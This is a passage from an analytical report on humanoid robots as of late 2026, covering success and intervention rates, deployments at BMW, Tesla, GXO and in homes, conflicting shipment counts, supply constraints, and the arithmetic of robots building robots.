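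The *intervention rate*, or number of interventions per hour of work, reflects how often the robot attempts the task, which a success rate does not. For example, if two robots each succeed 99% of the time and need a person after every failure, one that loads metal every 84 seconds needs help 0.43 times an hour, while one that picks an item out of a bin every ten seconds needs help 3.6 times an hour. If each intervention takes five minutes, the first robot stands still for about two minutes per hour of work and the second for 18.

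Robots can sometimes carry on after a failure without a person's help. Dyna Robotics reported in 2025 that a robot running its first model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no interventions, at about 60% of a person's speed. Its success rate was 99.4%, so it folded roughly five napkins badly, and each time it went on to the next one. A badly placed part in a welding fixture is a much bigger problem because it can stop the line.

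Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the task and its cycle time. In December 2026, the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub reported that the robot company RoboForce had reached 99.9% success. At BMW's pace, that would mean one failure every 23 hours, but on a ten-second task it would mean one about every three hours.

The intervention rate also has a weakness, because it counts a ten-second intervention the same as an hour-long one. For a robot with remote operators, the best measure is how many minutes of human attention it needs per hour of work, but almost no companies publish this.

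### Figure's robots at BMW

The best-documented factory job for a humanoid was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's second-generation robot, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put three of them on a welding fixture, each within 5 millimetres of the right position. An ordinary industrial robot then welded them. Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, ran for 1,250 hours and helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots did the work.

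Figure describes this as an 11-month deployment, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks for a single robot. That fits the six months of daily running Figure also mentions, so the rest of the time probably went on setup and testing. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, one for each car. The average was one cycle every 150 seconds, against a target of 84, so the robots did a little over half the work they would have done in the same hours at the target pace. They may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, so this doesn't prove that they were slow.

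Figure hasn't published how well the robots met its targets, as Assembly Magazine noted, though it presumably knows, because it says it logged every intervention. Figure says the forearm failed more often than any other part because the designers had to fit a lot of moving machinery and electronics into a small, hot space. For the next model, Figure 03, they removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

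BMW was satisfied enough with the pilot to continue. It concluded that humanoids can safely do precise, repetitive work, and that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to regular shifts faster than it had expected. BMW said it chose the body shop because it was already highly automated. Staff were used to new machines, and driverless vehicles already brought nearly all the material to the line. The paid-work standard requires places not built for robots, and a BMW body shop is close to the opposite.

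A conventional robot arm can also do this job if the racks hold every part in a known position, and many car plants load welding fixtures this way. Figure estimates that its robots took more than 1.2 million steps at BMW, or about 40 per car. An arm that could reach both the rack and the fixture would not need to walk or recharge. A humanoid makes sense there only if it saves the plant from rearranging its racks, or if the plant can move it to other jobs when the line changes.

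General-purpose models are much too slow for this line. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly in an Nvidia test, it took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision, according to 数智前线. At that speed, it could make about two decisions in the 37 seconds allowed for loading. In another Nvidia test, Astra reviewed the moves of a trained policy, and each attempt cost $17.72. At that price per cycle, a ten-hour shift at BMW would cost about $7,600.

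Figure 03 has a harder job in a different hall at Spartanburg. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, parts arrive jumbled in large containers, and the robot sorts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. No two containers are alike, so the robot can't repeat a fixed movement. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* argues that fixed automation and ordinary robot arms can't do this work, which would be a good reason to use a humanoid. But Figure calls the work a "first demonstration" and gives no hours, speeds or success rates.

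A BMW spokesperson quoted in Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* said the company was still validating the job and gathering experience, and would not discuss how many humanoid robots it might use. Each robot works for four or five hours on a charge before a second takes over, so BMW needs at least two to keep one post filled. Once the trolley is full, a simpler machine, either an automated tugger train or a wheeled transport robot, takes it to the line.

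BMW has been testing AEON, a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body made by the Swedish technology group Hexagon, at its Leipzig plant. AEON can use different hands, grippers and scanning tools, and BMW wants to use it to assemble high-voltage batteries and make components. The pilot was due to start in summer 2026. It will be more relevant to the forecast than another year of a robot loading sheet metal, because it tests whether one robot can do several jobs in the same plant.

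BMW assesses each robot on paper, tests it in a laboratory on real BMW tasks, tries it briefly in a plant and then runs a pilot. It has probably done more public testing of humanoids than any other independent carmaker, but it hasn't yet announced that any of them has moved from a pilot into routine production.

### Tesla, Hyundai and the Chinese makers

Several robot makers are their own first customers. These deployments are weak evidence that the robots are useful, because a maker has reasons to use its own robots even when they lose money.

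In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he was confident that several thousand of the company's Optimus humanoids would be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later, he said Optimus had done some basic tasks but was not in use in Tesla's factories "in a material way" (Electrek, 2026). The robots were there mainly to learn. Later in 2026, Electrek quoted him as expecting new Optimus robots to begin with "simple skills in the factory".

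By September, Tesla had increased Optimus production about tenfold in a few months but was struggling with the robot's intricate hands and with its own automated equipment, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the hands were breaking and that the AI could not cope with unfamiliar situations.

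Musk largely confirmed this in October. He told investors on a call that Tesla still had to improve the robot's AI, mechanical design and durability (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He wanted to be sure that a robot would not wear out after a month of use. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate things but tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike skin they don't heal.

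A robot's durability matters as much to a buyer as its intelligence. If a $30,000 robot works 20 hours a day and lasts a month, the hardware alone costs $50 per hour of work, more than most factory workers earn. If it lasts three years, the hardware costs about $1.40 an hour.

Tesla plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 of the new robots in an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks to produce training data rather than make cars. 胡 (2026) reports in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* that the robots first learn from human data and then practise by themselves, in simulation and in the real world. This training isn't paid work, though it may well be the right way to fix the AI. 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's third-quarter results gave no figures for Optimus production, orders or revenue. Tesla hasn't published working hours or interventions either.

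Musk now expects Tesla to deliver the first Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. Unless Tesla brings that date forward, the robots will arrive too late to do six months of paid work before the year ends, so Optimus can't help meet the paid-work standard.

Hyundai's timetable is slower still. In January 2026 the company, which controls Boston Dynamics, said that the Atlas humanoid would start work at its car factory near Savannah, Georgia, in 2028. Atlas is to start by sorting parts into order for the assembly line, much as Figure 03 does at BMW. Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng look at least as far along with their humanoids as Tesla, although all three have the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

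UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker whose Walker robots have worked in several Chinese car plants, has given one of the few public figures for speed. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the latest model was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The figure is fairly credible because a seller has no reason to understate it. A robot this slow can still match a person's daily output by working longer. At 40% of a person's speed, it does in 20 hours what a person does in eight. But this works only for jobs that can wait, such as stacking boxes overnight, and only if nobody has to stand beside the robot.

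Some of UBTech's largest orders in 2025 came from data-collection centres, which are real customers but use the robots to record training data while people teleoperate them. Xiaomi, like Tesla, makes both cars and robots and puts the robots in its own factory. The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) listed a factory milestone at Xiaomi in November, along with an effort by AgiBot, a Shanghai company, to measure its robots' productive work. If AgiBot counts only hours without human help, buyers would learn far more from its measure than from the number of robots it has shipped.

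### Warehouses

Agility's Digit has probably worked more hours than any other humanoid. It had worked 65,000 hours by September 2026, about 52 times the total for Figure's robots at BMW. Digit usually lifts plastic totes from a cart or shelf and puts them on a conveyor. The totes are all much the same, and the robot doesn't have to handle their contents.

GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, signed a contract for Agility's Digit robots in June 2024. Agility says the robots had moved more than 100,000 totes at a GXO warehouse in Georgia by November 2025. That is about 270 totes a day if they worked every weekday in between. A person moving one every 20 seconds would do that in an hour and a half, so the operation was small. The total doesn't show how fast Digit is, because Agility hasn't said how many robots were used or how many hours they worked.

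GXO pays for Digit under a contract usually called *robots as a service*, in which the maker owns and maintains the robot and charges a regular fee. If a customer keeps paying, that gives outsiders useful evidence that the robot is worth its fee, because the customer can stop if it isn't. A company that has bought a robot outright may keep using it only because it has already spent the money.

In November 2026 GXO agreed to expand its work with Apptronik, a Texan company that makes a humanoid called Apollo. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the rollout would take four years and depends on successful trials. GXO has roughly 1,000 warehouses, so even 1,000 robots would average about one per warehouse. Agility has started a pilot with AGCO, a farm machinery maker, according to The CODEW.

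Non-humanoid robots have a much stronger record in warehouses. DHL said in 2025 that Stretch, a wheeled robot from Boston Dynamics with a single arm and suction cups, could unload up to 700 boxes an hour from a lorry. DHL also agreed to take 1,000 more. A humanoid unloading lorries would have to compete with Stretch, even though it would need power for its legs, its fingers could break and it could fall over.

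Picking single items from bins is harder because a large warehouse holds millions of different products. In 2025 Amazon introduced a robot for this called Vulcan, which uses force sensors to feel its way around crowded storage bins. Its design lends some support to Brooks's view that robots need touch. Amazon said that Vulcan could handle about 75% of the items in stock, at about the speed of an employee, and that a person took over for items it couldn't move. HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026 that Amazon had since built a robot model with 62 billion parameters and was running it on 500 robots.

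A robot that can handle three-quarters of a warehouse's stock can be very useful, because software can send the rest, which the robot would probably drop, to people. Customers also accept some mistakes. Ambi's sorting machines drop a few packages an hour, and customers still pay for them. In a home, the owner has to deal with whatever the robot can't manage.

Amazon's robots don't count toward the paid-work standard because Amazon both makes them and is their customer, and it has designed its warehouses around machines. But they suggest that the most valuable robots of 2027 may look nothing like the ones Altman imagines walking down the street.

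### Homes

Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, according to company results reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). To succeed, a robot had to finish a whole chore, which was tidying a living room, folding towels or making beds. When the robots' AI model was trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour, they completed 9% of trials.

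Figure tested its robot in thirty homes, ten times as many as Physical Intelligence used to test π0.5, and the scoring was stricter, since π0.5 got partial credit. But Figure ran the trials itself, and nobody paid for the work. The failure rate was 44%, while Figure's target at BMW was less than 1%. If the robot had a 56% chance of completing each chore, a household that asked for three every evening would get all three done about one evening in six.

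NEO, a soft-covered walking humanoid from 1X, is the most publicized home robot. When 1X began taking orders in October 2025, it told buyers that NEO would do some chores by itself and that they could book a remote operator for anything it hadn't learned. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms and hands. Owners choose when an operator connects, and they can put rooms off limits and have the software blur people.

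When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before orders opened, an operator controlled every task she saw it do. Fetching a bottle of water from the fridge took more than a minute, and putting three things in a dishwasher took five minutes. At that rate, loading 40 items would take over an hour. A person can load them in a few minutes, and the dishwasher, a specialised machine that costs a few hundred dollars, then does the washing, which is the part people most want to avoid.

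Her test took place more than a year ago, and NEO's software may have improved since. But the test shows why the difference between teleoperation and autonomy matters to customers as well as forecasters. If an operator spends an hour loading a dishwasher, the owner or 1X has to pay for that hour, and the owner has to accept a stranger looking around the house. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, told Stern that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot.

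Teleoperation could still be a sensible way to start. If operators do nearly all the work in the first month and a tenth of it a year later, 1X will have made a useful robot by collecting data on the job, as Goldberg recommends. 1X could easily show whether this is happening by publishing the minutes of operator time per hour of chores.

For most households, the robots already worth owning are the ones that clean floors. A robot vacuum does its one job on most days without help, costs far less than a humanoid, and can't hurt a person or pet by falling over.

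### How much of this is useful paid work?

Sales of humanoid robots have grown much faster than the work they do. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled this year but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. HumanoidMegaHub, citing the research firm Counterpoint, attributes most of the third-quarter growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. A theme park may pay well for a robot because people want to look at it, but that demand can disappear once robots become familiar.

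Some recent customers are harder to classify. HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026 that the property company Mitsubishi Estate had put AgiBot humanoids to work in its Tokyo headquarters. Offices are built for people, so this could become good evidence for the forecast if the robots do several useful jobs there and the company keeps them after the novelty wears off.

The paid-work standard needs at least three satisfied customers. The main deployments compare with its other conditions as follows:

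| Deployment | Customer independent of the maker | Six months of regular work | Several kinds of task without teleoperation | Place not built for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Digit at GXO | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Optimus at Tesla | No | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Vulcan at Amazon | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| NEO in homes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |

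As of December 2026, no deployment meets every part of the standard. Digit comes closest to meeting the requirements for customers and hours, because several unrelated companies use it or are trying it. But it mostly moves totes, and so far it has done so behind barriers. NEO works in homes, which are the right kind of setting, and can do many kinds of chores, but in the only independent test described here, a person controlled it remotely for every chore.

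No robot at paid work yet does varied jobs reliably. Customers have got reliable work by narrowing the job until the robot rarely meets anything new, as factories have done for decades. The new models have made this quicker and cheaper. Almond needed only four days to get a robot smoothing the edges of its parts, and BMW moved skills from the laboratory to the production line sooner than planned. By July 2027, a customer could probably teach one robot three or four such jobs in the same building. If two other customers did the same, that would meet the standard, though it would be a much more modest achievement than a robot that does whatever its owner asks.

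## How many robots are being made and how fast that could grow

A robot that could learn several jobs in one building would change the economy only if manufacturers could soon build it in very large numbers. Altman's scenario of robots building robots starts with a first million humanoids. Manufacturers shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, a small fraction of a million but more than twice the total for 2025.

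### Why makers expect growth to feed itself

Humanoid makers expect each robot they sell to make the next one easier to sell. Working robots gather the data needed for better policies, and better policies attract more customers. Larger orders let the maker buy parts in bulk and automate its assembly line, which lowers the price. Because one body can do many jobs, a maker can also mass-produce a single model instead of designing a new machine for each customer. Industrial Automation India adds that, for this to work, humanoids must match the speed of specialised machinery.

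How much useful data the robots produce depends on who buys them. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Humanoids in data-collection centres record useful movements, but those that dance on stage give their makers almost no data on tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

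Engineers often describe falling costs with a *learning curve*, in which the cost drops by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Suppose that percentage is 15% for humanoids. Makers will have shipped a total of roughly 70,000 by the end of 2026, and reaching a million from there takes 3.8 doublings. That would cut the cost of a $30,000 robot to about $16,000.

Revenue per robot gives a rough check on prices. The Chinese maker AgiBot had revenue of 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped about 5,100 humanoids in 2025 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026. That comes to about 206,000 yuan ($31,000) per humanoid in both periods, even though AgiBot shipped nearly twice as many in half the time. Its costs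 may still have fallen, because the revenue includes other products and services and AgiBot may have kept any savings as profit.

Prices at Unitree, its main rival, do seem to be falling. Unitree's prospectus reports sales of 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average of about 166,400 yuan ($25,000), according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Unitree's revenue was 1.817 billion yuan, and Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 11,200 humanoids. Even if all the revenue came from humanoids, the average would be only about 162,000 yuan, and the true average must be well below that because Unitree also sells a lot of robot dogs. This doesn't prove that the same robot has become cheaper to build, because Unitree now sells a very basic humanoid for $4,900. The company is at least growing profitably, with a net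 profit of 387 million yuan, or 21% of revenue, in those nine months.

### Five counts of the same half-year

Estimates of how many humanoids makers shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

| Who counted | What they counted | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | over 22,000 |
| IDC | World | nearly 25,000 |
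| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 | China | over 40,000 |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compared three of these counts and concluded that nobody really knows the number. The IDC figure comes from Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The highest comes from an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, as reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The two Chinese bodies promote the industry, which may be why their counts for China alone exceed everybody else's counts for the world. Definitions probably matter too, such as whether to include wheeled or child-sized robots.

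Counterpoint's figures can be partly checked against the companies' own. They imply that UBTech shipped about 970 humanoids in the first half, and UBTech's half-year report gives 921 full-size ones. AgiBot says it had built 20,000 robots in total by September, and adding Counterpoint's figures for 2026 to the 5,100 from 2025 gives about 19,400. But market researchers can get individual companies wrong. CGTN (2026) reported in January that the consultancy Omdia estimated Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200 humanoids, a fifth fewer than Unitree later declared.

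Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). IDC gives China a lower share, 77.9%, but seems to be counting where the robots went rather than where they were made. If so, about a fifth of the humanoids shipped worldwide were Chinese exports.

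Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, up from an average of 11,000 per quarter in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint's latest count (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). If they ship as many in the fourth quarter, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, compared with the just over 50,000 that Counterpoint forecast in August. In June, Morgan Stanley expected China to sell only about 28,000 this year (Fortune, 2026).

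### Targets and deliveries

Chinese makers have shipped thousands of robots, while American makers are better known for their targets than for their shipments. The 2026 figures below are approximate because they combine Counterpoint's first-half numbers with its third-quarter market shares.

| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in January–September 2026 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,100 | 14,300 | about $31,000 of revenue per humanoid |
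| Unitree | 5,215 | 11,200 | $4,900 to $29,900 before tax |
| UBTech | 1,000 | 4,100 | at most $96,000 on average |
| Tesla | a few hundred at most | none to outside customers | not on sale |
| Figure | a few hundred at most | under 1,450 | not public |
| 1X | NEO not yet delivered | under 1,450 | $20,000 for NEO |

The limits on Figure's and 1X's shipments come from Counterpoint's rankings. Leju Robotics ranked fifth in the first half, with 650 robots, and Galbot ranked fifth in the third quarter, with about 800. Any maker outside the top five must have shipped fewer.

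**Tesla** has missed its targets by the widest margin. At a company meeting in March 2025, Musk said he hoped Tesla would build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and about 50,000 in 2026. Omdia counted a few hundred at most for 2025. In May 2026 Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars and converted their production line in Fremont, California, to Optimus. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to Lambert, citing The Information. Managers aimed for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

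If Tesla built 400 robots a week at the start of August and output rose steadily to 1,000 a week at the end of December, it would build about 15,000 in those five months, bringing its total for 2026 to about a third of Musk's figure. These robots would be a version that Tesla doesn't intend to sell. The company's October update to investors described production at Fremont as an "Early Ramp" and gave no target for output, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that Musk said in December that large-scale production could begin around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla eventually wants to make a million a year at Fremont, or about 20,000 a week.

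**Figure** announced a factory called BotQ in March 2025 and said its first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. It later set a goal of making 100,000 robots over four years. It has made fewer than 1,450 in nine months, which is at most a sixth of what the first line could make in that time.

In December 2025, 1X agreed to make up to 10,000 robots available by 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, though those companies don't have to take any. If they took all 10,000, the average of 2,000 a year would be a good business for 1X, but AgiBot already ships that many in about six weeks.

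UBTech's management first expected to ship 2,000 to 3,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026 and now expects to ship 5,000. The new target still looks difficult to reach. UBTech's shipments jumped to about 3,200 in the third quarter, but that figure includes a new line of reception and guidance robots, which don't count toward the target.

AgiBot's main target is revenue of more than 10 billion yuan by 2027. At its current revenue per robot, it would have to ship about 49,000 humanoids that year, nearly as many as the whole industry will ship in 2026.

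Prices show that the robots sold in large numbers are mostly not the ones that work in factories. UBTech took in 590.3 million yuan from its 921 full-size humanoids in the first half, or about 641,000 yuan each including services, nearly four times Unitree's average price in 2025. The $13,500 Unitree G1 is therefore probably the wrong machine to use when estimating the cost of robot labour. AgiBot's president for Europe and the Americas says more than 1,000 of the company's robots work in Chinese factories, about 5% of those it has built.

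### How far away a million is

Humanoids are still a small part of the robot industry. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and now have 5 million at work, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Companies also received almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, IFR (2026) reported separately. By these figures, humanoid shipments in 2026 will equal about 8% of industrial robot installations.

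Humanoid shipments are growing much faster, however. Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and shipments in 2026 will probably be about 3.4 times as high, at 54,000, while the federation expects installations of industrial robots to rise by 9%. The next table starts from 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and a total of 70,000 since the start of 2025, and ignores robots that wear out.

| Each year's shipments, compared with the year before | Shipments in 2027 | Total by the end of 2027 | When the total passes a million |
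|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 108,000 | 178,000 | early 2030 |
| 3.4 times, as in 2026 | 184,000 | 254,000 | early 2029 |
| 10 times | 540,000 | 610,000 | 2028 |
| 17 times | 930,000 | 1 million | end of 2027 |

The top row is close to what market researchers expect. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year. Omdia expects annual shipments to pass a million in the early 2030s. These forecasts may well prove too low, as Morgan Stanley's did this year. But hardly any industry that makes heavy machinery has grown 17-fold in a year from a base of 54,000.

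Even a million humanoids would be few compared with the number of people who do manual work. About 35 million Americans work in production, construction, maintenance, transport, or moving goods. Worldwide, farming and industry employ well over 1.5 billion people. A robot that works at 40% of a person's speed for 20 hours a day, every day, does the work of 1.4 full-time employees. If all 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 did that, they would replace about 53,000 people, or 0.15% of those 35 million Americans, while a million humanoids would replace 4%.

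The type of work also has to change. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, an earlier forecast by Counterpoint Research, projected that the total number of humanoids would pass 100,000 by 2027, which now looks almost certain. It also projected that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of the humanoids installed that year. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics together took 18%.

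### Joints, hands and magnets

A humanoid has roughly 30 powered joints, not counting its fingers, and each needs its own actuator. Shoulders and elbows often use a *strain wave gear*, in which an oval plug bends a thin, toothed steel cup so that the cup turns slowly inside a rigid ring. The gear is small, has almost no play and multiplies the motor's turning force about a hundredfold. Some humanoids' knees and ankles use a *planetary roller screw* instead, which turns a motor's rotation into a straight push. A ring of threaded rollers carries the load between the screw and its nut, so the screw can withstand the shock of a footstep. The threads must fit to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and makers usually grind them slowly on expensive machines.

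A million humanoids a year would need 30 million actuators. The 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 had about 3.6 million powered joints, assuming six each. Gear and screw makers would therefore have to produce about eight times as many units for humanoids as they now do for all industrial robots. They could probably do it, since car makers' suppliers make hundreds of millions of precision parts. But they would first have to order grinding machines and train people to use them, and few will do that based on a robot maker's targets alone.

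Quality may be harder to achieve than quantity. Lambert describes misaligned parts on the Optimus assembly line and suppliers that can't maintain quality at high volume. Quality problems matter more in a robot with many joints. If each of 30 actuators lasts an average of 10,000 hours, one of them will fail about every 333 hours, or every 17 days for a robot that works 20 hours a day. Hands add many more small moving parts that can fail.

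Magnets are mainly a political problem. The compact motors in robot joints use strong rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. If each humanoid needs 3 kilograms of magnets, a million would need 3,000 tonnes, only 1 or 2% of annual world production. But China could restrict exports even when magnets are plentiful. In April 2025 Musk told investors that Chinese licensing rules for magnets had affected Optimus production.

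China is now extending this kind of control to the robots themselves. From 29 December 2026 it will require export licences for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Chinese makers can still export these products if they get a licence, and they want to keep exporting. China exported 11.32 billion yuan ($1.675 billion) of robots to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). But an American company that buys its joints in China will have to plan for Beijing refusing a licence.

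In 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that avoiding Chinese suppliers would nearly triple the cost of parts for a robot like Optimus, from about $46,000 to $131,000. Chinese robot makers also rely on foreign suppliers to some extent. Many Chinese humanoids use computers from Nvidia, although the Committee of 100 says China can make everything a humanoid needs, from key chips to complete machines.

A lack of funding could also limit growth, particularly for the weaker companies. Investment in China's humanoid makers fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion yuan in October, according to Caixin figures quoted by Modern Robotics & A.I. China has more than 200 such companies, and the research firm GGII expects at least 15% of them to fail or be bought within three years. This consolidation might not slow production, because the three largest makers already ship three-quarters of all humanoids.

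### Robots that build robots

All these robots come from factories that rely on people. Altman's idea is that robots will eventually do that work, so that a larger fleet builds new robots faster. If each of N robots builds b new ones a year, and a share w of the fleet wears out each year, the fleet grows by (b − w)N a year. This growth is exponential, and the fleet doubles every ln 2/(b − w) years, or about 0.69/(b − w). With b = 1 and w = 0.2, it doubles about every ten months. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in less than nine years.

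The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| New robots per robot per year (b) | 4% wear out each year | 20% wear out each year | 50% wear out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 2.3 years | never |
| 0.2 | 4.3 years | never | shrinks |

Industrial robots are close to the 4% column. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, but the world's stock grew by only about 413,000, or 9%, so about 190,000 robots, or 4% of the stock, must have gone out of use. Humanoids will wear out much faster for some time. If they lasted only a month, as Musk has worried they might, w would be about 12, and no plausible value of b could match it.

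Robots already do some of the work of building robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its own robot arms to assemble new ones for decades, sometimes for weeks with nobody in the factory. Counterpoint reports that Tesla and Figure also plan to use robots on their production lines. But assembly is only the last step, and people still do most of the work of making castings, magnets, bearings and chips. Even with that human labor, the stock of industrial robots takes about eight years to double.

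### What b depends on

The labour needed to build a robot sets an upper limit on b. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, 60% of that pays for labour along the whole supply chain, from mining to assembly, and the average wage is $10 an hour. Building the robot then takes 1,800 hours of human work. A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 7,000 hours a year does the equivalent of 2,800 hours of human work, enough to build 1.6 robots, so b would be about 1.6. At an average wage of $5, building a robot would take twice as many hours, and b would be about 0.8. A value near 1 is therefore reasonable if robots can do every job in the chain and do nothing else. Altman's million is also about the right size, because making a million robots a year would take roughly a million people, and a million such robots could replace them.

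But making robots takes equipment as well as labour, so the stock of equipment has to grow with the fleet. Suppose a million robots can make goods worth a million robots each year, using mines, factories and machines that are worth two million robots and wear out at 5% a year. For the fleet and its equipment to grow at 23% a year, the robots must spend their entire output on building 430,000 robots (230,000 to enlarge the fleet and 200,000 to replace worn-out ones) and new equipment worth about 570,000 robots. The fleet now doubles every three years instead of every ten months, even though the robots are just as productive.

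Raw materials and energy matter less at first. A million humanoids that draw an average of 500 watts for 7,000 hours a year would use 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, about a hundredth of 1% of the world's electricity. A billion would use about 11%, which would require many new power stations. A billion 65-kilogram robots would weigh 65 million tonnes, roughly half as much as all the cars and vans built in a year. Time is a bigger problem. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, and robots can't make concrete set much faster or get permits sooner.

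The best-known recent argument for rapid growth of this kind is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. It describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive, followed by one in which robots replace them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and complete automation, the whole system might be able to copy itself about once a year, and they expect it to speed up as AI improves the designs. Their estimate is close to the ten-month figure and also depends on people no longer being needed anywhere in the chain.

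Economists have mostly disputed that condition. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back growth, however productive everything else becomes. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace people in nearly all work, but thought nobody could yet justify high confidence that it will happen.

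Even a few skills that robots lack could limit how far production can grow. If robots can do 90% of the labour in the chain, and the people who used to do all of it now do only the remaining 10%, output can rise tenfold, or a little over three doublings, before those people have no time left. If robots can do 99%, it can rise a hundredfold. Raising production from a million robots a year to a billion with the same number of people would require robots to do 99.9% of the work, including repairing a jammed rock crusher, inserting connectors and finding out why a batch of gears is noisy. The makers could hire more people, including those whose old jobs robots had taken, but growth would then depend on how fast companies can recruit and train workers, as it does now.

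For humanoids, b is close to zero today. Tesla's factory robots work only in supervised areas, on tasks that engineers have programmed one by one, and no maker has published figures showing that its humanoids reduce the labour needed to build more humanoids. The number of humanoids is still doubling about every six months, faster than it would with b = 1, because the starting number is small and people can easily build more. Makers could keep growing quickly to several million robots a year with ordinary factories and workers, as car makers did. They would need enough customers to reach that scale, but they would not need robots that can run a mine until much later.

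## Other dated forecasts and the pace of progress

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, thinks robots could be tidying rooms on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Rodney Brooks expects that no robot able to get around almost any American home will be on sale before 2030, even at a high price. Both could be right, because Wang is talking about what a robot can do and Brooks about a product for sale. Many disagreements about when robots will arrive are partly due to different definitions of arrival.

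### Dates from people who build robots

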